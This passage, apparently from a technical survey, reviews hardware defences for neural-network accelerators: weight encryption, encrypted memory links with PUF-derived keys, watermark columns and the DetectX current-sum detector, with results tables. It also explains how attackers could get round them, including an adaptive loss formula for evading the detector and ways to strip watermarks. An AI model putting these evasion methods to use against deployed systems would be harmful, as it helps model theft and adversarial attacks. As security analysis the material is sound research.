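| Network | Original | Stolen copy with encrypted weights | Original, attacked using encrypted weights | Original, attacked using true weights |
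|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.75% | 0.70% | 46.34% | 10.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.44% | 58.74% | 21.27% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 0.14% | 60.49% | 24.39% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.82% | 37.59% | 11.66% |

The stolen copies were useless as classifiers, but adversarial inputs made with them still lowered the original model's accuracy by 17 to 34 points. Cai and colleagues attribute this to transfer between models and to the parts of the network that the encryption leaves intact. They do not report a comparison with random noise of the same strength, which might account for some of the loss.

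An attacker might also repair the copy. At most 0.1% of the weights in any layer are wrong, so retraining on a modest number of labelled images could restore much of its accuracy. Cai and colleagues did not test retraining, but they considered a thief who recomputes the gradients to find the altered weights. By checking the weights with the 1,000 largest gradients in each layer, this thief would find on average between 9% and 41% of the altered weights, depending on the network. *SNNGX* (2024), a later scheme for spiking networks on resistive memory, ran a brute-force attack on a layer with 17 of its 1,152 weights encrypted. Such a test measures how hard it is to find the exact key, which matters less to an attacker who only needs a useful gradient.

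The scheme does not protect a layer while it is running, because the array has to hold the true weights to compute with them. Cai and colleagues decrypt each layer just before it runs and encrypt it again afterwards, so a thief who interrupts the chip finds only one layer decrypted. A thief who can interrupt the chip at many different moments could collect all the layers. An attacker who records layer values does not need to interrupt the chip, because every product they measure is computed with decrypted weights.

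Cai and colleagues estimate that decrypting the first layer of ResNet-101 delays the start by about 4 microseconds on phase-change memory and 1 microsecond on resistive memory. These estimates assume one write per weight, but precise analog programming takes many. Wear is a more serious problem. Tisha and Guin (2025), in *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories*, give the endurance of phase-change cells as $10^7$ to $10^9$ writes. At two writes per inference and 30 images per second, the encrypted cells would wear out after two days to six months. Cai and colleagues recommend the scheme for devices that run only occasionally, or in combination with a method that spreads writes across the memory.

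### Encrypting the connection to memory

A chip that cannot hold a whole model has to fetch its weights from external memory, where an attacker can tap the connection. *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes an accelerator, built by a group from MIT and IBM, that protects against both such tapping and power measurement. It computes inside its memory with digital logic, so its results are exact. The external memory holds the model encrypted, and the chip decrypts each piece when it needs it with ASCON, a lightweight cipher.

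The chip generates the key from small manufacturing differences, using a technique called a physically unclonable function. Each memory cell has two halves that push against each other. When the chip cuts and reconnects the link between them, the cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on which half is stronger. Noise can make an evenly matched cell settle either way, so the chip repeats the procedure and takes the more frequent result. The manufacturer receives the key once, in a secure environment, when setting up the chip. As Tisha and Guin point out, a key generated on demand does not have to be stored in non-volatile memory, where an attacker could look for it.

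The researchers attacked their own fabricated chip. MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* reports that about 5,000 samples were enough to steal information from an unprotected chip, while millions of attempts on the protected one failed. It describes the finished device as slightly less energy-efficient. The researchers' own slides give a much higher cost:

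| Precision | Energy efficiency, unprotected and protected | Area efficiency, unprotected and protected |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, 1-bit layer values | 90.2 and 6.94 | 3.01 and 0.49 |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit layer values | 14.4 and 0.89 | 0.67 and 0.061 |

Energy efficiency is measured in trillions of operations per second per watt, and area efficiency in trillions of operations per second per square millimetre. Ashok and colleagues report an energy overhead of 13 times for 1-bit layer values. With 8-bit values, which most image classifiers need, it is about 16 times. Much of this overhead probably comes from masking the arithmetic with three shares per bit, not from the cipher.

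If layer values cross the connection to the chip unencrypted, an attacker can fit the weights to them, even if the model was encrypted on its way to the chip. On an analog accelerator, layer values are the main thing left to encrypt during inference. Encrypting them protects against someone who taps the wires, but not against someone who controls the software that receives the decrypted values.

### Watermark columns

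Rahman and Burleson's second mechanism lets an owner prove ownership. They add two columns to the array and store a fixed pattern of conductances in them instead of weights. During inference, these columns produce characteristic currents that an owner who knows the pattern can check for. To keep a thief from finding the columns, the designer can vary their position and give them dummy activity.

The proof works only if the thief copies the extra columns that hold the watermark. Someone who clones the array cell by cell probably will, but a thief who recognises the watermark can leave it out, because the network's answer does not depend on it. Removing columns at random would damage the network, which gives the owner some protection. The watermark does little against an attacker who computes adversarial inputs. The attacker's fitted surrogate has two additional outputs, but the next layer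 never uses them, so their gradient is zero. The surrogate also stays on the attacker's own computer, where the owner cannot inspect it.

### Detecting attacked inputs from the current

A chip could also let the attacker learn the weights but reject the adversarial inputs made with them. *DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) sums the absolute values of all the first layer's outputs, which on a crossbar are proportional to the column currents. Adversarial changes tend to raise this sum, but in an ordinary network the difference is too small to detect them reliably.

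They therefore train the network in two phases. The first phase adjusts the weights so that the sum is near one target value for clean images and near a higher one for attacked images. The second phase freezes the first layer and trains the rest on clean and mildly attacked images to restore accuracy. On the chip, a small digital circuit computes the sum, looks up the probability that an image with that sum is clean, and compares it with a random number to decide whether to accept the image. The circuit uses about 2.7 nanojoules per image, 10 to 25 times less than detectors that are themselves neural networks.

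The table compares the protected system with an ordinary network. "Errors" are attacked images that the detector accepted and the network misclassified. The attacker used PGD with a budget of 8/255, ten steps and full knowledge of the network's weights:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary and protected | Errors with steps of 4/255, ordinary and protected | Errors with steps of 2/255, ordinary and protected |
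|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% and 80.1% | 61.9% and 1.5% | 53.2% and 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% and 50.1% | 96.7% and 0% | 94.1% and 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.5% and 42.2% | 90.7% and 12.4% | 88% and 59.4% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points. Its protection also depends on the attacker's PGD settings. On Tiny ImageNet, an attacker with no knowledge of the detector raised the errors from 12.4% to 59.4% by halving the step size, with the same budget. Smaller steps probably leave smaller changes in many pixels, and so raise the sum less. Device variation in the crossbars also lowered the detector's performance in a separate check, but the main tests did not include it.

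Moitra and Panda call the detector immune to attacks that target the network and the detector together, because it is not a neural network. That does not follow, since such an attack needs only a gradient, and the sum has one. Their attacks maximised the classification loss alone. An adapted attacker would maximise

$$L(x) - \lambda\,\Big|\sum_j |z_j(x)| - s\Big|$$

where $z_j$ are the outputs of the first layer, $s$ is a typical sum for clean images and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the detector.

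The matrix $W$ from the earlier example shows how little this can weaken an attack. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 4 and 1, and their sum is 5. Changing the inputs by +0.1 and −0.1 raises the difference between the outputs by 0.5 and lowers the sum to 4.9. Changing them by +0.1 and −0.067 instead raises the difference by 0.47 and leaves the sum at 5.

The example favours the attacker, because both outputs are far from zero. The first training phase pushes the outputs for clean images towards zero, where a change in either direction raises the sum. An attacker who adapts to the detector may then have to look for changes that the first layer barely responds to, and these might be less effective. Only a test can show how much the detector would hinder such an attacker.

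A hardware-in-the-loop attacker is well equipped to try this, because the proxy graph already contains the image and the estimated first-layer weights, which are all the attacker needs to compute the sum and its gradient. The detector's random decision, like read noise, helps an attacker who can try the same image again.
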